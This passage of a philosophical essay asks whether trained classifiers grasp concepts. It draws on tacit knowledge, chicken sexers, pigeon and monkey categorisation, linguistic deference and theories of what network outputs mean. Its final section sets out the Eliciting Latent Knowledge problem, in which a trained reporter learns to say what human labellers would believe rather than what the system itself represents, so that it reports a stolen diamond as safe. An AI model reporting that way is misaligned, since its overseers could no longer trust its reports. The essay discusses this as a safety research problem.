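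Polanyi explains such cases by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his awareness of the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. Similarly, we attend to a person while relying on the details of their face, and our knowledge of those details is tacit. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they picked the wrong ones.

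Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the cyclist's movements, but insists that she could ride before anyone had studied them. He also doubts that such findings could replace the skill, because a learner who has practised every movement separately must still discover how to combine them.

Polanyi also says that tacit knowing can be identified with understanding, as long as understanding includes practical skill. The people in his examples rely on features to attend to something beyond them. A doctor, he says, diagnoses the presence of a disease and not its appearance. The retina classifier's sorting resembles tacit knowing because it relies on features that nobody has listed, but its accuracy does not show that the classifier treats the look of a retina as a sign of anything else.

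Héder and Paksi write in *Non-Human Knowledge According to Michael Polanyi* that Polanyi credited every living thing with some tacit knowledge, even an amoeba hunting for food. The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher John McDowell deny that animals know anything, Collins partly because he thinks that only those who can have explicit knowledge can have tacit knowledge. If an amoeba has tacit knowledge, then having some is not enough to grasp a concept. On Collins's view, a classifier that cannot state anything lacks even tacit knowledge.

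### What chicken sexers know

Philosophers' favourite example of tacit recognition is the chicken sexer. Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to stop feeding them as soon as possible, but the sexes look alike until adult feathers start to appear at five or six weeks. A professional sexer can separate them within hours of hatching by squeezing open the vent under the tail and looking inside. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* quotes the sexer R. D. Martin, who says that sexers sort 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour and that many of the decisions involve intuition. A former colleague told Martin, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." According to Horsey, experts say they often have no idea how they decide.

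This has made the trade seem mysterious. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017) calls the experts' accuracy a riddle. In letters quoted by Canadian Poultry Magazine, poultry keepers asked whether the method worked only for a few Japanese with "an extra sense" or whether a normal person could learn it.

Farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex day-old chicks. In the 1920s, the Japanese discovered what to look at. Horsey says teachers passed this discovery on explicitly, by discussing rare and confusing chicks with their pupils and pointing out the telling cues. By 1934, according to Pacific Standard, one Japanese school had trained more than 1,400 sexers.

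Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill people could gain from one such cue. Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see what distinguished males from females in a published set of pictures. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years, to circle the part that mattered. Carlson circled a swelling about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females.

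Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and university teachers who knew nothing about sexing chicks to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. About half the novices then spent roughly a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shapes to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, sorted the same pictures. Because the set contained many unusual chicks, Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated what each group would have scored if each type had been as common as it is in a hatchery.

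| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Correct if types were as common as in a hatchery |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The 16 novices who sorted the pictures twice without instruction went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice does not explain the instructed novices' improvement. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, which was higher than the 0.57 between two randomly chosen halves of the professional group. The share of the variation in the professionals' scores that could be predicted from the novices' scores, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 4% to 67%.

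The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. A professional normally handles a live chick and can change the pressure on an unclear bead to see how its shape responds. The five professionals reported accuracies above 99% at work. Some of the pictures were misleading. In one, the camera was pointed straight along a female's bead, which made it seem to bulge, and all five professionals called her a male.

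The job also requires more than the rule. The professionals said they had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy, but some needed years to learn all the rare types. One said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. The rare types mattered because one hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sorted chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer had to be right 35 times out of 36, or about 97% of the time, to break even. Someone who got 90% right, as the instructed novices might have done, would have owed the hatchery $2.60 for every hundred chicks.

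Unlike the sexer in Brandom's example, the real sexers told their interviewers that they looked for the bead, and most of what they did with the pictures could be written on one sheet of paper. The trade is therefore a poor example of a skill that nobody can put into words. It may still involve some tacit recognition, because nobody in the study wrote down how to recognise the rare types, and none of the five sexers remembered learning from simple diagrams. They had learned by sorting live birds and having an expert check the results.

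Like the ophthalmologists looking at retinas, the novices already had the concept of a male and lacked only a way to sort by it. The professionals had the concept too. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and checked its sex organs, so by "male" they meant more than a bird whose vent looked a certain way.

### How a taught skill can become hard to explain

If teachers point out the cues, it is puzzling that experts later cannot say which ones they use. Horsey thinks that they still use cues but have lost conscious access to them. He compares this to reading, which most adults experience as recognising whole words at a glance. In experiments by Guy Van Orden and colleagues, people who had to say whether a word was the name of a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing.

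Horsey also draws a comparison with bird-watchers, who learn to identify a distant bird by its "jizz", an overall impression that they cannot break down into features. Jizz is reliable, but bird-watchers usually want a further check. He tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The impression must have depended on the tail, though nobody could have said so beforehand.

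Horsey argues that unconscious learning can pick up a cue only if the learner attends to the right place. People naturally attend to faces, so they learn to recognise them without lessons. They don't naturally notice a pinhead-sized swelling inside a chick, so a teacher has to point it out, and after thousands of chicks the learner responds to it without thinking. The evidence for this is indirect, since Horsey did not measure what sexers attend to. But his account explains why exposure alone taught farmers nothing for so long. It also implies that an expert's saying "I just see it" is weak evidence that there is no procedure to recover.

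### Learning hidden rules in the laboratory

Nobody knows exactly what a learner in a hatchery has picked up, but in the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber devised a task in which the experimenter at least knows the rule. He drew a diagram of points joined by arrows, each marked with a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to the exit and writing down the letters produces a string that is "grammatical" in this artificial grammar. Reber asked people to memorise some of these strings without mentioning any rules. Afterwards he told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings did too. They did clearly better than guessing, though they could say very little about the rules. In the many later versions of the experiment, people typically get 60% to 70% right.

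Reber concluded that the participants had unconsciously learned something of the grammar's abstract structure. David Shanks and Mark St John (1994) reviewed this and similar research and thought the tests for awareness were too weak. They held that a fair test must cover the information people use to sort, and must be at least as sensitive as the sorting task. Asking people to state the rules of the grammar fails the first requirement if they sorted the strings without using those rules.

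People who learn to sort strings of letters by whether they fit an artificial grammar probably learn which letters go together, not the grammar itself. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau showed one group only the pairs of letters that occurred in grammatical strings, and this group later sorted whole strings about as well as people who had studied the strings themselves. Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks were good enough to account for how accurately people sorted. Someone who has noticed that certain letters often go together can say so if asked about letters, but can't describe the diagram of arrows that defines the grammar.

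This changes what the experiment shows about grasp as well as awareness. The experimenter is testing for the concept of a string the diagram can generate, but the participants may be sorting by a different concept, perhaps that of a string made up of familiar pairs. The two concepts pick out the same strings often enough to produce a good score. Without further tests, that score doesn't show that the participants have tacit knowledge of the grammar.

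Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire (1993) showed dot patterns to patients with amnesia and to healthy people. All the patterns were distorted versions of one pattern that nobody saw during training. The patients later sorted new patterns into members and non-members of the category about as well as the healthy group, but they were much worse at recognising patterns they had already seen. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain learns categories through a system separate from the one that remembers individual items.

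But people might learn the category during the test. The members stand out because they resemble one another, while the non-members have little in common. Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery (1999) told healthy volunteers that patterns had been flashed too quickly for them to notice, though there had been none. The volunteers still sorted the test patterns well above chance. So the patients may have relied less on unconscious memory than it seemed, but their success still suggests that people can sort by similarity without recalling much of the examples.

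Radiologists provide a better case of tacit recognition. Karla Evans and colleagues (2016) showed them mammograms for half a second each and asked whether each image was abnormal and where the abnormality was. The radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal images about as well as someone who favours neither answer and is right about 69% of the time, but their guesses about the location were no better than chance. Their judgments of whether an image was abnormal were better than chance even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one.

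In that last condition no tumour was visible, so the radiologists must have been responding to something else that tends to go with cancer. Evans and colleagues think it is a property spread widely through the tissue. The radiologists could not point to it or describe it. Yet nobody would doubt that they have the concept of cancer, because they know how tumours grow, what a biopsy would show and what to tell the patient. They learned this through years of medical training, not from the half-second glimpse.

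### Pigeons sorting photographs

Animals have no medical training and cannot report a rule, so if they can sort photographs of natural things, they show how much sorting is possible without the knowledge people bring to the task. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to peck a key when a picture contained a person and to hold back when it did not.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended this to trees, water and one particular woman, whom a photographer followed for a year. They assigned each of 11 pigeons one category and used between 1,600 and 1,840 pictures per category. The trees could be near or distant, bare or in leaf, and partly hidden. Each bird saw 80 slides a day. When a slide showed the bird's category, pecking sometimes produced grain; otherwise, pecking produced nothing and kept the slide on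 the screen longer.

After about 75 sessions, the pigeons had ten more with only new pictures. Herrnstein and colleagues used the area under the curve to measure how well each bird's pecking rate separated pictures inside the category from pictures outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the retina classifier scored 0.97. The pigeons averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 each for water and the woman. They did not treat a stick of celery as a tree, and most rejected a picture of the woman's husband wearing her scarf. When the experimenters chose a set of pictures they found hard themselves, nine of the eleven birds fell to roughly chance level.

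Herrnstein and colleagues looked for a feature common to all the tree pictures and found none. The trees did not have to be green, leafy, woody or upright, and things in the other pictures could be any of these. The researchers suggested that the birds respond to clusters of features similar to those that people respond to, with no single feature necessary or sufficient. This is plausible, but it relies on the experimenters' failure to find a simpler cue, and such a cue can go unnoticed for a long time, as the bead did for almost twenty years in Biederman's case.

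Herrnstein and Loveland thought that their pigeons learned so quickly because they already had the concept of a person and only needed to apply it to photographs. Dittrich and Adam (2010) point out that birds may not see photographs as we do, since the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 310 million years ago. A bird could sort photographs of people correctly without seeing people in them. Evidence is mixed on which parts of the pictures matter. In one experiment, pigeons could tell apart two pictures that differed only in whether they contained a person, but in another they relied mainly on unidentified features of the background. Aust and Huber repeated the original task in *The role of item- and category-specific information in the discrimination of people* to separate what birds learn about individual pictures from what they learn about the category.

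Pigeons can learn a great deal about individual pictures. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) describe an experiment in which William Vaughan and Sharon Greene divided 320 slides into two sets at random, so that no category could help, and pigeons still learned to tell the sets apart. With 160 slides, the birds remembered at least some of them two years later. Cook and colleagues trained two pigeons for 700 sessions, randomly assigning each picture to the left or right feeder. By the end, one bird chose the correct feeder 73% of the time with 1,825 pictures in the set.

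To estimate how many it remembered, they assumed that the bird was always right about pictures it knew and right half the time about the rest. If m is the share it knew, then

accuracy = m + ½(1 − m)

An accuracy of 0.73 gives m = 0.46, and 46% of 1,825 is about 840 pictures. Their own calculation, averaged over the final months, gave slightly lower figures for this bird and about 830 for the two birds together. The formula treats a half-remembered picture as either known or unknown, so the birds could have had some memory of many more pictures.

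A pigeon with a memory like that could learn a training set of 700 slides without noticing that half of them showed trees. Herrnstein and colleagues' new pictures matter because the birds had no memory of them. But a bird could sort new pictures correctly without forming a general idea of a tree. It might compare each new slide with hundreds of remembered ones and peck if the most similar had produced grain, with no separate representation of what trees have in common. Psychologists call this an exemplar account, and many accept something like it for human categories too.

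### Errors that reveal the cue

Correct answers alone rarely show what an animal is responding to, so its mistakes matter as much as its score. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained seven capuchin monkeys to tell slides with people from slides without. The monkeys had the concept by the usual standard, since they sorted new slides correctly at first sight after seeing as few as 20 examples in some cases and 100 in others. Three of them also did well on a separate collection of slides.

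The errors suggested something simpler. The monkeys tended to treat a slide without people as a picture of a person if it had a reddish patch in it, such as a slice of watermelon. Skin and clothing put reddish patches in many pictures of people, so a monkey that looked for them would be right most of the time, on old slides and new ones alike. The second collection did not expose the cue, because people have the same colouring in any collection. (Networks do something similar with cues in their training data, which is a matter for the tests in a later section.)

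Shigeru Watanabe, Junko Sakamoto and Masumi Wakita (1995) trained some pigeons to peck at paintings by Monet but not Picasso, and others to do the reverse. The birds then correctly sorted new paintings by both artists, and treated Cézanne and Renoir like Monet, and Braque and Matisse like Picasso. They could still sort the paintings when the experimenters removed the colour or blurred the pictures, so neither colour nor sharp edges could have been the only cue. Turning the Monets upside down made the birds sort them less accurately, but turning the Picassos upside down did not, possibly because the birds saw recognisable objects in the Monets.

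The pigeons' sorting does not show that they have the concept of Impressionism, because an Impressionist painting has a certain place in history as well as a certain look. A modern forgery of a Monet may look exactly right, but a person with the concept can understand that such a forgery is not an Impressionist work even if no one has exposed it. Nothing the pigeons did suggests that they could draw this distinction, and it is hard to see how a peck could express it.

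Pigeons can also sort medical images. Richard Levenson and colleagues (2015) gave them microscope slides of breast tissue, some benign and some malignant. The birds began at chance, reached about 85% correct in roughly two weeks and did almost as well on slides they had not seen. Pooling several birds' judgments raised accuracy to 99%. The birds also learned to spot the small calcium deposits in mammograms that can be a sign of cancer, and did so in new images too.

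In the same study, the pigeons also learned to classify suspicious masses in mammograms as benign or malignant, but they did no better than chance on new images, so they had evidently memorised the training images. Their results on the training images alone would not have distinguished this from their success with the tissue slides. Testing the birds on new tissue slides therefore ruled out plain memorisation, but it did not show which visible pattern in the tissue they were using. A pigeon that sorts such slides as well as a trained pathologist still knows nothing about cells, disease or patients, so the slides must contain enough visible information to be sorted without that knowledge.

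Some categories that people find easy are also hard for pigeons. In one experiment, pigeons had 49 sessions with 80 drawings of a closed curve and a dot, and never learned to sort them by whether the dot was inside the curve. They succeeded only after the experimenters coloured the inside bright red, then dark red, and finally black like the background, and even then they had limited success with new drawings. No local patch of colour or texture marks the inside of a curve, so the result fits the view that pigeons do best when a category correlates with visible features they can learn one by one. It doesn't prove that they use only such features for trees.

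Brandon Turner and Edward Wasserman (2023) trained pigeons to sort artificial patterns into categories, including some that no simple rule could separate, and found that a very simple computer model learned them in much the same way. The model linked features of the patterns to responses and adjusted the links after each error, much as training adjusts a network's weights. If pigeons also sort photographs this way, their success and a network's have the same explanation, and the success of one is not evidence that the other grasps anything.

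### When an animal's sorting counts as having a concept

Some researchers have tried to say what an animal must do, beyond sorting, to show that it has a concept. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser (1991) used the example of ants that carry their dead out of the nest. These ants respond to oleic acid, which forms in decaying corpses. If someone dabs it on a live ant, its nestmates carry that ant out too, even as it struggles. The ants sort the dead from the living well enough under normal conditions, but they clearly lack the concept of death.

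Allen and Hauser proposed that an animal with a concept must have an internal representation that is not tied to one perceptual cue, so that new kinds of evidence can change how it responds. As a test, they suggested playing a monkey the recorded call of her dead infant. A mother who understood that the infant was dead should react differently from one who merely noticed that it was missing. D'Amato and Van Sant's monkeys seem to lack such a representation of people, at least in photographs, since they responded to a watermelon as they did to a person, much as ants respond to the acid as they do to a dead ant. It is less clear whether Herrnstein and colleagues' pigeons had such a representation of trees. They coped with very different views of trees, but they saw only photographs and were never given any other kind of evidence that a tree was there.

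In later work, Allen held that we have good reason to credit an animal with a concept if it can sort instances from non-instances, detect some of its own sorting errors, and learn to sort better by detecting them. The chicken sexers meet all three conditions. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, a sexer who doubted a classification would check the whole tray again, and an expert's colleagues would examine a doubtful bird. In the pigeon experiments, the correction came from the feeder. A bird that pecked at a picture of celery got no grain, and nothing in the results suggests that it noticed its error in any other way.

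Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) argue that an animal with the concept of red must recognise red in different things, recognise other properties of the same red thing, and represent red as one colour among others, as opposed to a shape or a material. Its response must also depend on more than the stimulus in front of it. Their best example is Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg. When shown a green wooden triangle, Alex could name its colour or its shape, depending on which he was asked about. He could also say in which respect two objects were alike.

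This comes close to the Generality Constraint, but it requires something an experimenter can observe. Herrnstein and colleagues had the materials for such a test, because many of their slides appeared in more than one of the three experiments, often inside the category in one and outside it in another. But each bird took part in only one experiment, so no bird had to classify the same picture first as showing a tree and then as not showing water. The birds therefore showed only the first of Newen and Bartels's abilities, recognising one kind of thing in many settings.

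Stephen Lea (1984) suggested that the animal must treat the members of a category as connected, so that what it learns about some of them carries over to the rest. Vaughan tested this in 1988 with 40 slides of trees, which he divided into two sets at random. He rewarded pecks at one set until the pigeons had learned it, then repeatedly switched the reward between the two sets. Eventually, the birds needed only the first few slides after each switch to change their response to the others, so they were treating each set as a unit.

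That is more than sorting, and it partly meets Brandom's requirement that a classification should have consequences. But the sets were random, so a concept of either one could only be about which slides had gone together in the past. A pigeon that passes Lea's test with real trees may have a category that has the right members and guides what it expects, but a pigeon can also pass with Vaughan's sets, which correspond to no kind of thing. The test measures whether a category works as a unit in the animal's learning, which seems necessary for a concept but not sufficient.

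Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes (1994) doubt that such proposals give any clear meaning to the claim that animals have concepts. Psychologists developed their theories of concepts, including those based on typical examples and remembered instances, mainly to explain how people use words. Chater and Heyes argue that it is unclear what those theories would be about in animals without language, and that calling an animal's ability to discriminate a concept adds nothing to the description of that ability. This seems fair for the basic pigeon experiments, where saying that a bird has a concept of a tree adds few predictions to saying that it pecks at new pictures of trees.

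They are less convincing about Alex. His answer depended on both the question and the object, so it could not be predicted from a list of the objects he could tell apart. A sceptic can still explain his answers as a larger set of trained associations between questions, objects and sounds. But that explanation also has to account for new combinations of objects and questions, and an experimenter can test its limits by continuing to vary them.

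## Concepts and verdicts taken on authority

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who knows the road to Larissa could guide travellers there. He says that a man who has never been there and doesn't know the way, but has a correct opinion about it, would be just as good a guide as long as his opinion stayed correct. Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more highly than correct opinion.

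Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move. An untethered statue is worth little because it runs away. True opinions do good while they last, but they also tend to escape until their owner ties them down by working out the reason for them, which turns them into lasting knowledge. The second guide has never worked out why this road leads to Larissa, so a confident stranger might talk him into taking another.

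The retina classifier has only part of what Plato asks for. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it always gives the same photograph the same score, and no argument can change a correct verdict. But this stability doesn't come from reasoning about why the verdict is correct. A doctor who relies on the classifier is rather like a traveller following the second guide. She may well reach the right verdict, but neither she nor the classifier can explain why it is right.

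### Knowing that a sentence is true

People who take something on authority may lack both the reason for it and an understanding of what they have accepted. Woods (2019), in *Four grades of ignorance-involvement and how they nourish the cognitive economy*, distinguishes four grades of knowledge, the first of which is knowing that a sentence expresses a truth without having to understand that truth. Billions of people know in this way that E = mc², but far fewer know even the gist of it, that anything with mass has an equivalent amount of energy. Woods calls this grade "anselmian" after St Anselm, who wrote that he believed in order to understand. Woods admits that ranking the grades is tricky.

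People get this kind of knowledge mostly by being told, and Woods thinks they could hardly learn without it. His example is a textbook on set theory that opens by stating which axioms conventional mathematics is based on. A student who doesn't yet understand that sentence and won't accept it as true will have a very hard time with the rest of the book.

Brandom's woman with the wand has knowledge of this kind. If she has good reason to trust the wand, she knows that "The cat is grivey" is true, but she has no idea what it means. However accurately she sorts, she remains at Woods's first grade. Neither the wand nor a classifier with a single output reaches even that grade, because Woods requires an anselmian knower to recognise sentences and believe that they express truths.

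### Elms, beeches and arthritis

A speaker can also depend on other people for the meaning of a single word. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and associates both words only with a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" still refers to elms, and he would be wrong to call a beech an elm. The word's extension, the set of things it applies to, is the same for him as for a botanist. His idea of an elm can't determine that set, because it is identical to his idea of a beech.

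According to Putnam, speakers divide the work of using a language. Everyone to whom gold matters, including people who wear or sell gold rings, has to learn the word "gold", but most of them can rely on the few who can tell whether a ring is really gold. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, unlike a hammer. Relying on others in this way to determine what one's words or concepts apply to is called deference.

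Putnam supports this with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet where people use the words "elm" and "beech" the other way round. His duplicate there is identical to him molecule for molecule and has the same thoughts running through his head, but when the duplicate says "elm" he means a beech. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head".

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) applies a similar argument to thoughts. A patient has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

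Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. Up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, he has the same pains, the same bodily history and the same words passing through his mind. But nobody in that community has taught him a word that means arthritis, so he has no beliefs about arthritis. He fears he has some other condition in his thigh, and he may be right. Burge concludes that the contents of the man's thoughts depend partly on the people around him, and that in the actual situation he has the concept of arthritis although he misunderstands it.

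According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, many philosophers rejected this conclusion at first, but few still did by the early twenty-first century. McKinsey still rejects it in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, arguing that the example comes nowhere near showing what both sides of the debate have claimed it shows. Another objection to Burge is that the patient has a private concept that covers thighs as well as joints, so what he told the doctor was true. But then it is hard to see why he took the doctor's reply as a correction, since he could have answered that he was talking about something else.

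According to *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor*, Gareth Evans and Putnam disagreed mainly over a principle of discrimination, which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. Roughly, the principle is that a person can think about something only if they can tell it apart from other things. If Evans is right, Putnam can use the word "elm" as part of a common practice without being able to think about elms in the fullest sense. Classifiers are good at telling things apart, but Evans's Generality Constraint also requires a thinker to recombine concepts freely, which a network with one output can't do.

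### How deference differs from sorting

Putnam has the concept of an elm but can't sort elms from beeches, whereas the classifier can sort retinas but it is doubtful whether it has the concept of a man. The two cases also differ in other respects, so they are not exact opposites.

| | Sorts instances | Has an account of the category | Can reason with the concept | Treats others as able to correct it |
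|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam on elms | No | Only that elms are common deciduous trees | Yes | Yes |
| Burge's patient | Often, but he includes his thigh | A mistaken one | Yes | Yes |
| Woman with the wand | Yes | None | Barely | Yes |
| Retina classifier | Usually | None that anyone has recovered | No | No |

If Putnam hears that a disease is killing the country's elms, he can infer that a common kind of tree is dying out and ask a gardener whether the tree outside his window is at risk. The inference requires no particular skill with elms. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls such steps non-content-specific because the same principle governs them whatever their subject. A basic network instead learns a large set of separate dispositions, such as producing "train" for one range of images and "cherry" for another, and how it handles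 the first range has little bearing on how it should handle the second. Shea argues that human concepts link the two styles of computation. On that view, Putnam has the part of the concept used in general reasoning, which a classifier lacks, and relies on botanists for the part used to identify elms.

The network is corrected in a different way from the patient, although its training consisted entirely of correction and the last column of the table may therefore seem unfair to it. The patient's doctor gives him a general reason, which he can apply at once to his calves and to everyone else's limbs. A label corrects the network's score for one photograph, and the effect on other photographs depends on how the small changes in the weights happen to alter their scores. The patient also believes he was wrong about a disease that the doctor knows more about. Training can make the network's scores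 agree with the labels whether or not anything in the network represents the labels as reports of a fact.

Putnam gives sorting an important place, saying that we could hardly use the word "elm" if nobody could recognise elms. A classifier could take over this work, as acid does when a jeweller tests a ring for gold, but nobody thinks the acid has the concept of gold. One might instead credit the concept to the whole community, including its instruments. Chen and colleagues allow for this with what they call a distributed system, in which understanding need not lie in any one member. Even if the community grasps what an elm is, though, each part of it may not, as Putnam's own ignorance of elms illustrates.

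Deference also shows that having a concept is different from understanding it well, though "grasp" usually covers both. Putnam and the patient have their concepts, but neither understands his concept well. If other people can supply a speaker with a concept, the next question is whether they can also supply the understanding.

### Whether testimony can pass on understanding

A stranger who asks a local the way to the station and gets an honest answer then knows the way. Many philosophers think that understanding is harder to pass on. Linda Zagzebski, in *On Epistemology* (2009), holds that nobody can give it to another person directly. At best, a good teacher recreates the conditions in which she came to understand something and hopes that the pupil will come to understand it too.

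Alison Hills gives a more detailed reason in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose a trustworthy friend tells a woman that eating meat is wrong. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. The friend could add that farming makes animals suffer, and the woman could believe that too, but for Hills this is still not enough. A person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about a similar case, such as eating oysters. These are abilities, and people don't generally gain abilities by believing what somebody says.

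Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), replies that some understanding is easy. If a householder knows what fuses do, and an electrician tells him that the lights went out because a fuse blew, he needs nothing more to understand the failure. He can explain it to his family and predict that a new fuse will fix it. This seems right, but it is a weaker objection to Hills than it appears, because the householder already had the necessary abilities and the electrician supplied only a missing fact.

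Training labels fare badly by either standard. A label gives the network a verdict on a photograph but no explanation, and the network starts with random weights, so it has no background that would make understanding easy. Training does produce an ability, but through practice with correction, much like that of the professional chick sexers, rather than by instilling beliefs. The ability extends to new photographs, which is a small part of what Hills requires, but not to explaining a verdict or saying what would follow if the patient were a woman.

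Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist and doesn't believe in evolution. Her school requires her to teach it, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils now know this, although their teacher doesn't, since she doesn't believe it. If Lackey is right, people can gain knowledge from a source that lacks it.

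This removes one objection to learning from classifiers, that they have no beliefs to pass on, but it doesn't support the idea that they understand their verdicts. The teacher understands what she is telling the children, and she is reliable because she keeps to a syllabus written by people who do believe it. The retina classifier similarly owes its reliability to the people who recorded the patients' sex, but it has nothing like the teacher's understanding.

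### What "class 949" means

The people who supply labels may also determine what a network's outputs mean. Philosophers disagree about which connection with strawberries gives the ImageNet classifier's "class 949" its content.

A theory of content has to allow for mistakes, so an output can't simply mean whatever causes it. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, Shane (2018) describes how Microsoft's image-recognition service tagged a photograph with "sheep" although it contained none. If the tag meant whatever caused it, the service would have been right, just as Millikan's child would be right to call a lion "kitty". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits Fodor with the argument that causes alone cannot determine what a state represents.

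Labels can make it possible for a classifier to be wrong. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that a name refers to whatever its first users anchored it to, however little later users know about it. The book's example is SmartCredit, a program that rates borrowers. People had labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and training scored the program by how well it agreed with them. The book suggests that this anchors the program's output to high risk, so that it can later be wrong about a borrower. By the same reasoning, "class 949" means strawberry because the labellers were classifying strawberries, and the service's "sheep" was a mistake about sheep.

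Another theory relies on the functions that a network's internal states acquire through training, which is a form of selection. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the function of a configuration of weights is whatever it contributes to reducing the training error. An internal state that reduced the error by responding to strawberries would then have the function of indicating strawberries.

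Both theories make content depend on history, which has odd consequences. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", an exact physical copy of a person, formed by chance. If content comes from history, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, though he talks and acts just like the original person. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to print the weights of the ImageNet classifier, a network with those weights would sort strawberries as well as the original, but on these theories its "949" would be meaningless.

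Burge's example has a counterpart here. Suppose two laboratories train identical networks on identical pictures, with the number 949 attached to the same ones. In one laboratory the labellers mean "strawberry" by it. In the other they mean "strawberry or strawberry-shaped sweet", but none of the pictures shows such a sweet. The trained networks are identical. If labels fix content, then outputting 949 for a picture of a strawberry-shaped sweet is a mistake for the first network but not for the second. That may be right about meaning, but it is hard to see what the first network has grasped that the second hasn't. Burge's patient is also physically identical in his two communities, but he can ask his doctor what the word covers, and he would get a different answer in each.

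In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a network's internal states can have meaning independently of how people interpret them. They argue that some language models have the right causal and historical relations to the world for this. They explicitly do not claim that the models understand anything, and they say that having such meaning is probably not enough for understanding. They also argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for such meaning, so an image classifier's states don't get meaning just from its having been shown pictures.

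Another difficulty is that training on ImageNet rewarded the network for matching what annotators had accepted, which usually, but not always, corresponds to what is in the picture. The annotators saw a picture with a proposed label and checked whether the label was valid, rather than deciding for themselves what the picture showed. They did not know what other classes existed, and more than a fifth of the pictures contain objects from several classes.

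### The truth and what the labeller would say

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center posed a general version of this difficulty. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and to predict well it has come to represent a good deal about what is happening in the vault. The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. They use situations in which they are sure of the answer, and adjust the reporter until it answers correctly.

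The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers according to what the system represents about the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and answers with that. Write T(x) for the true answer in situation x, and L(x) for the answer the labeller would give. If the labellers are never wrong in the training set, then

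T(x) = L(x) for every x in the training set

and both reporters have a training error of zero. They come apart when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe, even if the system's own predictions depend on a representation of the theft.

Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, since the labellers can only label situations they can judge. Mistaken labels make things worse, because wherever a labeller has been fooled, L matches the label and T does not, so training favours the human simulator. Christiano and his co-authors considered remedies such as helping the labellers to judge harder cases or penalising reporters that need more computation. For each one, they described a situation in which training might still produce the human simulator. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center paid $274,000 for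 the most promising of 197 proposals from outside, but none was a complete solution.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes what could happen in the worst case and doesn't estimate how often it would. Even if it is rare, the possibility matters for grasp, because the diamond's being there and people's thinking it is there are different concepts. A system that sorts vaults by whether people would think the diamond was there may have a perfect record without needing the concept of the diamond's being there. The patient in Burge's example defers to doctors because he thinks they know about arthritis, and he would stop deferring if he learned that his doctor had mixed up the files. The human simulator would have no such reason to stop, because its only standard of correctness is the labeller's opinion.

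### Learning from a weaker authority

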